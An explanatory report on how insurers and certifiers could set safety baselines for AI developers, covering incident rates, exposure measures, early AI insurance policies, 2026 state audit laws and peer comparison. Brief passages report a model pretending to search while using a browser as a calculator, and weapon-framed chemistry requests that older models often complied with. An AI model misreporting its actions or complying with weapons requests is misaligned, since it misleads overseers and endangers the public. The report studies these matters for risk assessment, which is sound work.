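# Setting baselines for insuring or certifying AI safety performance

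## What is a safety baseline, and what do insurers and certifiers use it for?

A safety baseline is the level of safety performance that an insurer or regulator expects of a company and uses to judge its actual record. For an AI developer (a company that builds AI systems and offers them to others), the baseline could be a number of harmful errors per million answers, or a number of break-ins per thousand hours of work by AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The baseline is normally an *incident rate*, which is the number of defined safety incidents divided by *exposure*, the amount of activity that could have caused harm. Dividing by exposure matters because ten incidents in a billion conversations is a much better record than ten in a thousand.

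An insurer or regulator can derive a baseline from the developer's own past record (a *self-referencing baseline*), from the records of comparable developers (a *peer baseline*), or from a fixed level of acceptable risk that doesn't depend on past records (an *absolute standard*). Workers' compensation insurers, aviation authorities, hospital payers, electricity regulators and carbon market administrators have long used such baselines. For AI developers, only parts of such a scheme exist so far: a few specialised insurance policies with low limits, and state auditing laws whose main duties begin in 2028 and 2029.

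### Premiums, payouts and certificates

An insurer needs a baseline to set a premium (the price of cover) and may need another to decide when a policy pays out. A certifier needs one to decide whether to grant or withdraw a certificate. These baselines need not be the same number.

Take an invented company whose customer-service chatbot gives a million answers a year, 95% of them correct. Suppose that one wrong answer in 5,000 ends in a successful claim, at an average cost of $20,000. The 50,000 wrong answers then produce ten claims, and the expected loss is

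exposure × incident rate × average cost = 1,000,000 × 0.00001 × $20,000 = $200,000 a year.

To set the premium, the insurer starts from that figure and adds its expenses, its profit and a charge for the capital it must hold against a bad year. For this purpose, the estimate mainly has to be right on average. If accuracy falls to 85% and nothing else changes, the number of wrong answers triples and so does the expected loss, to $600,000.

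The parties to an insurance contract can set a payout trigger wherever they like, even if it isn't a correct estimate of anything, provided that they can measure performance against it and ordinary fluctuation won't cross it. Suppose the insurer checks the chatbot by grading 200 of its answers. A chatbot whose true accuracy is still 95% will score below 94% by chance in roughly one such test in five, so a trigger at 94% would often pay out when accuracy had not declined. A trigger at 85% would almost never pay out by mistake, but it would also leave the company without cover if the chatbot's true accuracy fell to 90%, which would double its error rate.

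A certificate rests on a judgement that the risk is acceptable to the people who bear it, and expected loss is not enough to make that judgement. An accuracy of 95% may be acceptable for questions about parcel deliveries but intolerable for questions about drug doses. An insurer can cover a dangerous activity profitably for years if the premium is high enough, so a policy, even one with a well-calibrated price, is weak evidence that anyone has found the activity safe.

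### Pricing by past losses and pricing by safeguards

*Experience rating* means setting a policyholder's premium partly by its own past losses. Two firms of the same size in the same trade start at the same price, which the insurer then raises or lowers according to each firm's claims over the last few years. Because a single firm's record over so short a period depends a good deal on luck, insurers combine it with the record of the group. The method is attractive because insurers can charge safer firms less without needing to understand what makes them safer.

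The alternative is to base premiums on what the insurer can inspect before anything goes wrong, such as test results, monitoring and security controls. Policyholders then earn lower premiums by taking precautions. But the insurer has to know which precautions work, since a firm can install a safeguard that looks good on a form and prevents nothing. Experience rating, by contrast, can't distinguish a developer that has narrowly escaped several catastrophes from one that has never come close to one, because both have the same loss record.

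The case for inspection is strong for AI, and *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) makes it at length. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in this market, and so has an interest in arguing that the market can work. Trout regards the usual complaint about missing loss data as a distraction, because every new risk lacks loss data at first, and because an insurer can cheaply stress-test a live AI system, unlike a nuclear reactor, by *red-teaming* it (deliberately attacking it to see how it fails). Trout does accept the worry that the technology may change too fast for actuarial models, which assume that historical losses predict future ones.

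Trout has cyber insurance in mind as a model. Cyber insurers used to rely on long annual questionnaires that policyholders filled in themselves. They now scan policyholders' systems continuously, and they have converged on a few controls that they require of everyone, such as multi-factor authentication. This approach only partly carries over to AI. The scanning transfers well enough, since an insurer with access can test an AI system as often as it likes. The list of required controls is harder to transfer, because multi-factor authentication keeps working when the policyholder buys new software, while a safeguard that worked for one AI model may fail on its successor.

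Trout's other precedent is nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers with very little data estimated the frequency of serious incidents at roughly one in 400 reactor-years. By Trout's account, that was within the right order of magnitude, while the government's estimate of one in 20,000 was not. This is an encouraging example of experts making a good estimate with little data. But reactors change little from one decade to the next, so there was time to check the insurers' estimate. An estimate for a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its day) may be obsolete before anyone can check it.

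Insurers can fall back on a cruder method, pricing by company size, scale of deployment and economic sector while ignoring precautions. Trout points out that these premiums still discourage excessive activity because they rise with activity, although the insurer loses a way to reward care. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout is answering, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that make firms reduce the risks at all. Neither side has loss figures from AI policies, so they are arguing over which older line of insurance AI cover will resemble.

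### The Armilla policy at Lloyd's

One early AI insurance policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, centres on a baseline. Several insurers at Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market, agreed to underwrite it. According to *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times report reprinted by Armilla, the policy covers legal fees and damages when a customer or another third party sues a company over an underperforming AI tool. The buyer is typically the business that uses the chatbot, not the developer of the underlying model.

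The policy pays out only if the insurer judges that the system performed below initial expectations, so a mistake alone is not enough. The company's example is a chatbot that at first gave correct information 95% of the time and later only 85%. The Decoder's *Lloyd’s insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* likewise describes cover against drops in performance. This is a self-referencing baseline, because the insurer compares the chatbot's later performance with its own first test result.

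That measures how much a chatbot's performance has declined, not how dangerous it is. A chatbot that starts at 80% and stays there makes a third more errors than the one that fell to 85%, but it never triggers the policy. A percentage of correct answers also gives a wrong opening time the same weight as a wrong drug dose. In the Air Canada case, a tribunal ordered the airline to honour a discount that its chatbot had made up. Armilla said that its policy would have covered the loss if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. Whether the insurer paid would therefore depend on how often the chatbot used to be wrong, even though the passenger received the same false promise either way.

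The contract may still be reasonable. A buyer who knowingly accepted a 5% error rate may want protection only against something worse, and insurers generally prefer to cover unexpected losses. The policy also involves the other two kinds of figure, though the published accounts give no number for either. Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, said that the company assesses a model and gets "comfortable with its probability of degradation", which is the estimate needed to set a premium. Tom Graham of Chaucer, one of the underwriters, said that his firm would refuse systems it judged excessively prone to breakdown, which is a private judgement of acceptability made before offering cover. A regulator who wanted to borrow from this policy would learn more from which systems Chaucer refuses than from the 95% and 85% figures.

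Other underwriters also tie their expectations to a particular system. Carrier Management (2026) describes a method in which the insurer assesses a "target model metric" for each model, taking account of the industry, the use, the underlying foundation model (the general-purpose model on which a product runs) and the version deployed. Hunton's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* notes that some policies go further and cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. Such a baseline applies to one version of one product, so it provides little information about a developer's safety over several years, in which time the developer will replace the product more than once.

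### The insurance market in late 2026

Policies like Armilla's are a small part of the market. Most of the AI risk that insurers carry is in policies that do not mention AI, which the trade calls "silent" cover. The broker Aon puts the share at more than 90%, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. A silent policy has no separate price for AI, so nobody has had to estimate an expected loss from AI for most existing cover.

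Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies. Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which writes the standard forms that much of the American industry uses, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering more for other exposures, including AI agents. Hunton cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for commercial general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. That count overstates how much coverage has been withdrawn, because a filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion. Some insurers adopt the standard forms automatically, but Hunton describes the actual rollout as limited. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* predicts rapid adoption as policies come up for renewal, and reports that some carriers, including Berkley, have already written absolute AI exclusions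 into policies for directors' and professional liability. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that it will advise clients to look elsewhere if their insurer imposes AI exclusions.

An insurer that excludes a risk has no need to measure it, so exclusions don't provide baselines. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly criticizes insurers for regulating AI by withdrawing coverage when they could be setting the standards under which they would cover it. It cites a 2025 Geneva Association finding that generative AI fails three of the nine criteria insurers traditionally use to decide whether a risk is insurable, and has difficulty meeting five more.

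RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) gives the broadest survey, covering AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings. Misinformation is the most common type of incident, while the lawsuits mostly concern intellectual property. This mismatch makes it harder to set a baseline, because an insurer who counted lawsuits would form a quite different picture of the industry from a regulator who counted incidents. RAND also identifies five mechanisms through which AI could cause losses to accumulate across many kinds of policy at once, which weakens the usual assumption that one policyholder's losses are independent of another's.

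Where insurers do offer explicit cover, the amounts are small compared with the exposure of the largest developers. Munich Re, a reinsurer, sells a policy against errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million. Insurers who specialise in AI told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest companies are accumulating potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These estimates come from people who sell the product, but developers' own documents also indicate large exposure. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made public the registration statement for its share offering in October 2026. As quoted by National Law Review, the company warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could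 be too big*, adds that the filing discloses uncapped indemnities and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance did not fully pay. The settlement was thirty times Munich Re's top limit, although the loss was not catastrophic.

A low limit also changes what the insurer needs to know. Suppose a developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but an insurer that caps its payout at $50 million expects to lose only $50,000 a year. It can price the policy soundly without knowing whether the disaster would cause $1 billion or $10 billion of damage. The premium depends on the expected value of min(*L*, *m*), where *L* is the loss and *m* is the limit, while the public bears all of *L*. A certifier that adopted the insurer's baseline would also be ignoring losses above the limit.

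The Wall Street Journal reports that insurers often underwrite AI policies using simulated tests of how likely the product is to make errors, which amounts to an informal audit. So far these audits serve the insurer and its client. Three 2026 state laws are meant to create a more public form of audit.

### What the new audit laws require

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315) in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and begins on January 1, 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Civil penalties are up to $1 million for a first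 violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version (the one that one chamber passed and sent to the other), defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It sets no numerical limit on how likely such an event may be. Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, the thresholds the developer itself uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with these duties, explains any material deviations and assesses the internal controls.

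So the auditor checks conduct against a document that the developer wrote. A developer that keeps to lax thresholds can pass while one that misses its own stricter thresholds fails. Financial auditors similarly verify a company's accounts without saying how much profit it should make. It is useful to know that a company does what it claims to do, but this doesn't establish the level of risk. The bill does create some data for a future baseline, because developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. But the state's annual report, due from 2029, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, so outsiders could not use it to compute any one developer's incident rate.

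California passed two laws that took their final form on September 9, 2026. The first creates a register of auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell a covered AI audit without registering, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that state law requires for an AI system. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". They must also report whether the client has kept to its own internal safety standards, a check much like the one in Illinois.

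The companion measure, SB 813, concerns *independent verification organizations*, auditors whom the state designates as having shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Its drafts came closer to an absolute standard than any other American measure discussed here. Under an early version, private bodies would have certified AI models and revoked certification from those that fell short. Developers of certified models would have been presumed in court to have taken reasonable care. By June 2026 those provisions had been removed, but the bill still required a state commission to write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, the advanced standard had to include criteria for whether a system had achieved and maintained a level of risk appropriate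 to its purpose and to the harm it could do. The bill left the commission to determine that level.

The enacted text has neither standard. As CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records, an organisation that applies for designation submits the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and a state agency decides whether it qualifies. Developers do not have to hire a designated organisation. A court may treat an audit under an identified standard as relevant to a lawsuit, but not conclusive. An earlier definition of a covered audit would have tested whether a system met minimum safety and reliability requirements, but the legislature replaced it with the one about internal controls.

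None of the three laws gives the auditor a level of performance to expect. This is understandable, because a legislature that picked a number in 2026 would have had little to base it on. The committee's analysis quotes Anthropic acknowledging in 2024 that working out which standards AI systems should meet would take years of iteration. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the California laws are a first step towards later audit requirements. The closest thing to a published baseline may come from the verification organisations, which must send the state a yearly summary of their standards and methods, starting no sooner than twelve months after designation. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the application rules. If it takes all of that time, the first summaries will arrive in 2029. The law does not require two organisations to expect the same performance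 from the same model.

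## What can be counted as a developer's safety performance?

Whoever sets the performance level that these laws leave open must first choose what to count. The candidates are claims paid, reported incidents, near misses, safety evaluation results, and audited practices. The measures closest to real harm produce data slowly, and developers control most of the faster ones.

### Claims, incidents and near misses

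Insurers ultimately care about claims paid. A developer can't easily distort these, because a claimant, an insurer and sometimes a court have examined each one. But there are few of them, and they arrive late. A lawsuit over a chatbot's advice may take years to settle, by which time the developer has probably retired the model that gave it. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that no histories of closed claims exist yet for AI agents. Claims also omit harm that was uninsured, fell below the deductible, or has no legal remedy.

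Incident reports are available sooner. The AI Incident Database, a public crowdsourced collection, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). That total covers all developers and years, so the annual count for one developer is far smaller. Incidents can also be reported months after they happen.

Most incidents probably never reach such a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it; the database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its scope. If each filter passes 70% of one developer's remaining incidents and 80% of another's, the database will capture 12% of the first developer's incidents and 26% of the second's. The second developer will then look more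 than twice as dangerous, even if both had the same number of incidents.

Some harms are also more likely than others to pass these filters. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as emotional dependency rarely produce an event that anyone reports. One product can also generate many entries, so the number of entries isn't the number of separate failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the American securities regulator. OpenAI, which makes no such filings, had more incidents than every company that does except Alphabet. The count alone doesn't show what the incidents cost, or whether OpenAI's products are unusually dangerous or merely popular and closely watched by journalists.

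*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers hold much better records of their own systems than the public databases do. Legal reporting duties may lead developers to disclose some of this information. The EU AI Act requires companies whose AI systems pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents, and the Illinois bill includes a 72-hour reporting rule. For setting a baseline, a modest number of incidents reported under one fixed definition is more useful than a large collection of press stories.

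Near misses are failures that someone caught before they did harm. They are more common than harmful incidents, so they yield data faster, but the developer controls nearly all of it. Their link to harm is also less direct than it looks. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the probability that a system fails from the probability that a failure causes harm at a given level of automation:

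P(harm) = P(failure) × P(harm | failure, automation).

Near-miss logs help estimate only the first factor. If a developer lays off half the people who review its agents' work, the remaining reviewers will catch fewer failures, so the number of logged near misses will fall just as the second factor rises. Aviation has a mature system of confidential near-miss reporting, but the same paper finds the equivalents in medical AI and content moderation less standardised. An insurer that raised premiums for each near miss would also give the developer a reason to stop reporting them.

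### Evaluation results and audited practices

An evaluator with access to the current model can test it at any time, which removes the delay. However, it is hard to tell how much harm a score implies. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks (standardised test sets), warns that halving a toxicity score need not halve actual harm. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined whether HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, measures a single tendency to refuse, and found that several separate dimensions predicted models' responses far better than one did. Two models with the same score may therefore fail on different requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world.

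The result also depends on whether the evaluator tests the model with or without its safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) reports a rough version of both tests on two OpenAI models that are now old, GPT-4o and o1. Both answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, so they had similar dangerous knowledge. When the questions were rewritten as requests from someone building a weapon, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. An insurer pricing ordinary misuse needs the compliance rate, but the knowledge score matters more if the fear is that thieves will steal the model and remove its safeguards.

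Audited practices are an even less direct measure of harm. An annual audit yields one observation a year, often little more than a pass or a fail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and they can rule out serious deception only at the highest level. The top two levels aren't feasible yet. The paper also warns that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes, so it recommends continuous monitoring and fresh reviews after major events.

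Property insurance offers a precedent for basing premiums on audits of safety practices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a schedule that grades American communities from 0 to 105.5 on their fire protection, and property insurers charge less where the grade is better. The precedent applies only in part to AI, because insurers have had a century of fires to check such grades against, while no one has yet shown that AI developers with good audits cause less harm.

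The most defensible main measure of a developer's safety performance is therefore probably a count of serious incidents under a fixed definition, taken from the developer's own logs, with an outside auditor checking the logs. Insurance claims can then supply the cost of each type of incident. Evaluations are most useful for a new model with no incident record.

### Choosing the denominator

An insurer needs a measure of exposure to turn a count of incidents into a rate. The usual proxies are revenue and company size. Trout and colleagues call these crude, since a firm that occasionally summarises documents with AI may have the same revenue as one that runs fleets of customer-service agents. They would prefer to meter usage directly, as some car insurers record driving.

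Usage can be measured in several ways. The number of users shows how widely a product has been adopted, but not how much people do with it. The number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, reflects how heavily it is used. However, "reasoning" models can use orders of magnitude more tokens for a small gain in performance, so the incident rate per token can fall without anything becoming safer. Agent-hours suit long tasks better, but a faster agent does more in an hour, and an agent waiting for a reply adds hours with almost no risk.

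Counting actions comes closest to measuring harm, provided that some actions count more than others. Xu and colleagues score each action partly by how hard it is to reverse, and an action that only reads data scores zero. An insurer could similarly count only payments, deletions and changes to live databases.

The choice can decide whether a record looks better or worse. Take an invented developer whose incidents rise from 20 to 40 in a year:

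| Unit of exposure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Incident rate, year 1 | Incident rate, year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 1.5 million | 20 per million | 26.7 per million | +33% |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 20 per trillion | 4 per trillion | −80% |
| Agent-hours | 2 million | 6 million | 10 per million | 6.7 per million | −33% |
| Irreversible actions | 4 million | 8 million | 5 per million | 5 per million | none |

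Irreversible actions are the best of these units for agents, because they are how an agent can do lasting damage. For a chatbot that only talks, the nearest equivalent is the number of messages. The insurer has to rely on the developer's logs to classify actions, whereas it can check tokens against invoices. However, tokens are easy to pad with harmless activity. A contract could name actions as the unit and keep tokens as a cross-check.

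### The incident-to-usage index

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* tries to calculate such a rate for the whole industry, modelled on road deaths per mile driven. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, built one index of incidents and another of usage, set both to 1 in 2023 and tracked them to 2025.

The incident index averages four series: generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures, and Anthropic's disclosures. The disclosures cover topics such as content moderation, banned accounts, and reports of child abuse material. The usage index averages user numbers for Gemini and ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed, and business spending on model access. The spending counts twice in the average.

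By 2025 the incident index was 3.77 and the usage index was 19.26 (2023 = 1). Annual growth was therefore √3.77 − 1 = 94% for incidents and √19.26 − 1 = 339% for usage, which the paper rounds to 100% and 350%. The ratio of incidents to usage fell to 3.77 / 19.26 = 0.196 of its 2023 value. The headline fall of about 80% is therefore correct, but it covers two years and is equivalent to about 56% a year.

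The company then recomputed the ratio with some of the series removed. With any one series removed, the 2025 ratio is between 11.2% and 30.9% of its 2023 value. With any two removed, it still falls in 35 of 36 cases. The exception is when the incident database and the lawsuits are both removed, leaving only the companies' own disclosures. The incident index then reaches 145.8, which would put the ratio at more than seven times its 2023 value. Trout and colleagues reasonably attribute this partly to missing 2023 data. But they also write that no pair of sources drives the conclusion, when removing this pair reverses it.

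The results of these tests are also hard to reconcile with the appendix's description of both indices as simple averages. Removing one of four non-negative numbers can raise their average by at most a third, which would take the incident index from 3.77 to 5.03, but the appendix gives 5.94 for the version without the incident database. The usage index rises to 33.58 without ChatGPT's users, although a simple average could not exceed 23.1. The treatment of missing years may explain this, but the description is too brief for a reader to reproduce the figures.

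The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation series grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of the first to the second fell only to 87.5% of its 2024 level. This may understate the progress, because a company that spends more on detection finds more violations.

The paper suggests that under-reporting to the incident database may be growing as AI becomes routine, which would also exaggerate the fall. It argues, however, that the measured fall is a conservative estimate, because the companies' figures include harms that they prevented. This holds only if prevented harms have become a larger share of those figures, since a constant share cancels out when each series is divided by its own 2023 value.

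The paper claims only to show the direction of change. It has three annual data points, mostly about consumers, and doesn't estimate the absolute level of risk. An insurer could reasonably conclude that usage is growing faster than reported incidents and that it should update its exposure figures often, but treating the 80% as a discount would be a mistake.

### What a clean record can prove

Serious incidents are rare enough for luck to matter a great deal. If they occur independently at a constant rate λ per unit of exposure, the number *K* in *n* units follows a Poisson distribution:

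P(*K* = *k*) = e^(−λ*n*) (λ*n*)^*k* / *k*!

The average incident count is λ*n* and the standard deviation is √(λ*n*). A developer whose true rate is ten incidents a year will usually have between about four and sixteen. If it has five the next year, that is weak evidence of improvement, because a count of five or fewer would occur about 7% of the time even if the true rate hadn't changed.

When there have been no incidents, the formula reduces to P(*K* = 0) = e^(−λ*n*). Setting this to 5% and solving for λ gives 2.996/*n*, or about 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the rate, because a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring if the true rate were any higher. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the same arithmetic. Its sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behaviour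 whose true rate is 0.003%.

For catastrophes that have never happened, the rule gives an upper bound too high to be very reassuring. Suppose five developers have each run frontier models for three years without a catastrophe. That makes 15 developer-years, so the bound is 3/15, or a 20% chance per developer per year. Lowering it to one in a thousand would take 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe.

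Measuring exposure in conversations doesn't help. The bound per conversation will be tiny, but the insurer has to multiply it by the number of conversations next year. If total past exposure is *n* and next year's exposure is *m*, the bound on the expected number of catastrophes next year is 3*m*/*n*. When *m* equals *n*, the bound is three. If exposure keeps growing by 350% a year, *m* is 3.5 times *n*, and the bound is more than ten. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, but a clean record can't rule it out. The calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that conversations are independent, even though millions of copies of one model share the same flaws.

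Tests run into the same limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift the odds between two hypotheses, a harm rate *p* and a rate half as high. After *n* harmless answers, the odds on the worse hypothesis are multiplied by

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*.

With 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, the odds fall to about 7% of their earlier value if the harm rate is 1%, which is strong evidence, but only to 77% if the rate is 0.1%. Even 100,000 independent prompts can't halve the odds once the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

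Kaur, who works in a security company's research laboratory, argues for tests that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, rather than larger tests. If an attack succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt would be as informative as about 4,400 harmless answers at the 0.1% rate. Those percentages are illustrative, and measuring the real ones for a catastrophic harm would require models already known to be catastrophically unsafe.

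Any figure for catastrophic risk has to come from a model of how a catastrophe might unfold. Near misses can show how often the early steps happen. The chance that an early step leads to disaster is still largely an expert judgement, and an insurer or regulator should label it as one.

### Evaluation scores and behaviour logs as pricing data

Because there is so little loss data, several researchers propose pricing AI risk from tests or logs. Trout and colleagues would estimate the probability of a loss from performance evaluations, which test a system under the conditions it will normally meet, and the upper end of the loss's severity from red-teaming. These tests have an advantage over loss tables because they assess the current system instead of its predecessors. However, the paper doesn't compare any test scores with later losses.

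The most detailed design is the "trace-economic underwriting" of Xu and colleagues. It prices a single episode, made up of a customer, a task and a *trace* (the log of everything the agent did). Fixed rules sort each action into a class such as reading, writing or deleting. They then score it on how irreversible it is, how far the damage could spread, how uncertain it is, when in the task it comes, and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. The scores, together with the value of the customer's exposed assets, give a claim probability *p*, a loss size *S* and an attribution factor *v*. The expected claim is

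*L* = *p* × *v* × (1 − *ρ*) × E[min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)],

where *D* is the deductible, *C* the policy limit and *ρ* the share of the loss that the customer keeps.

On a simulated portfolio, this method had an average pricing error of $569, compared with $17,700 for a single flat price. The close fit is unsurprising because the simulated losses come from the same kind of rules as the prices. Human reviewers accepted 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged, which supports the logic of the rules but doesn't show that the dollar amounts are right. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and don't offer their figures as final insurance rates.

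Their more informative test used 5,000 real runs by coding agents. The trace score reached an AUC of 0.637, where AUC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a good one (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). A simpler statistical model based only on which tools the agent used reached 0.658. The researchers prefer their own score because a claims adjuster can inspect it. That is a fair reason, but the score is a weak predictor. The method also requires agents with a defined role and limited permissions, so it suits a particular deployment better than a developer's general-purpose model.

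*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) likewise turned 68,058 runs by AI agents into loss records for a simulated insurance market. The agents' mistakes were real, but the paper again used a set of rules to assign each one a cost.

OpenAI has run a better test of prediction, though of behaviour rather than losses. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had an unreleased model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, they compared the predicted rates with the actual ones. Across 60 comparisons, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

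That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some misbehaviours are far more common than others and even a crude forecast would get the ordering mostly right. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. But it beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half. Its worst error was for using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, which was 21 times as common as predicted.

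This is encouraging for baselines built from a developer's own past, at least when the models are similar. Outsiders can't easily repeat the exercise, because the conversations belong to OpenAI. When Sheahan and Carroll substituted a public collection of older chats, most predictions were within a factor of about ten of the true rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the misbehaviours most relevant to agents, where insurers most need the information.

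None of these studies shows that a score predicts later financial losses. Insurers could test this by recording each policyholder's score when a policy begins and comparing it with the claims at the end, but they would need many policies. Suppose two groups with equal exposure, one with good scores and one with bad, produce five and ten claims respectively. Even if scores had no bearing on claims, the bad-score group would have ten or more of the fifteen about 15% of the time. A single insurer with few AI policies could therefore wait years for an answer unless it pooled its records with others.

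## Should a developer be compared with its peers, with a fixed standard or with a world without AI?

If insurers pooled their records, they could also judge each developer by the others' results. Alternatively, an insurer or certifier could look outside the industry, to a fixed limit on risk, to people doing the same work, or to a world in which the model doesn't exist. This choice can matter as much as the record itself. Take an invented developer whose agents cause eight serious incidents per million irreversible actions:

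| Comparator | Incidents per million actions | How the developer looks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the other developers | 6 | 33% worse |
| Worst of the other developers | 16 | 50% better |
| People doing the same work | 20 | 60% better |
| Fixed limit | 1 | Eight times over the limit |

### Yardstick competition

*A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), by the economist Andrei Shleifer, gives the classic argument for peer baselines. The paper is about regulated monopolies whose regulator doesn't know how low their costs could be. If the regulator bases each firm's price on that firm's own costs, the firm has little reason to cut them. Shleifer proposed basing the price on the average costs of similar firms elsewhere, so that each firm keeps whatever it saves and can't get a higher price by being wasteful.

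The same idea works for incident rates. Suppose five developers have rates *r*₁ to *r*₅, and an insurer sets the first developer's baseline at

*b*₁ = (*r*₂ + *r*₃ + *r*₄ + *r*₅) / 4,

with a surcharge or discount proportional to *r*₁ − *b*₁. Because *r*₁ doesn't appear in *b*₁, the developer can't loosen its own target by having more incidents, and doesn't tighten it by having fewer. The insurer must leave the developer out of the average for this to hold. If it averaged all five, a developer that cut its rate by 1 would also lower its baseline by 0.2, and would keep only 80% of the reward.

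Shleifer's argument applies poorly to frontier AI. It requires firms that are alike, or that differ in ways a regulator can measure and correct for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts only five companies at the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. If one developer's customers are mostly programmers and another's are mostly teenagers, equal care will still produce different incident rates. With only five developers, a regression that adjusts for four characteristics will generally fit every record exactly, which leaves no gap between expected and actual performance to reward or penalise. Comparing narrower products, such as coding agents with other coding agents, would help, partly because smaller developers could then serve as peers.

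A peer baseline avoids penalizing developers for a problem that affects them all. If attackers find a trick that works on every model, all five rates rise and so do all five baselines, so nobody pays a surcharge. The insurer still faces more claims, and the public more harm. A peer baseline can therefore help an insurer divide the total premium among developers, but the insurer needs other evidence to set the total. A certifier also needs other evidence to decide whether even the best developer is safe enough.

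Comparing developers with their peers doesn't cancel out bad luck that affects only one of them. If each of five developers averages ten incidents a year, independently of the others, the gap between one developer's count and the average of the other four has a standard deviation of √(10 + 10/4) = 3.5. The standard deviation would be 3.2 for a comparison with a fixed figure, so the loss of precision is small. One unusual peer can distort the comparison more. If one of the four has 50 incidents and the rest have ten each, their average is 20, and a developer with 15 incidents gets a discount despite having more incidents than three of its four peers.

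Shleifer's scheme also fails if the firms collude. Each developer's target depends only on the other developers' performance, so five developers can loosen one another's targets by all cutting their safety spending. So few firms might not even need an explicit agreement, since each can watch what the others publish and release.

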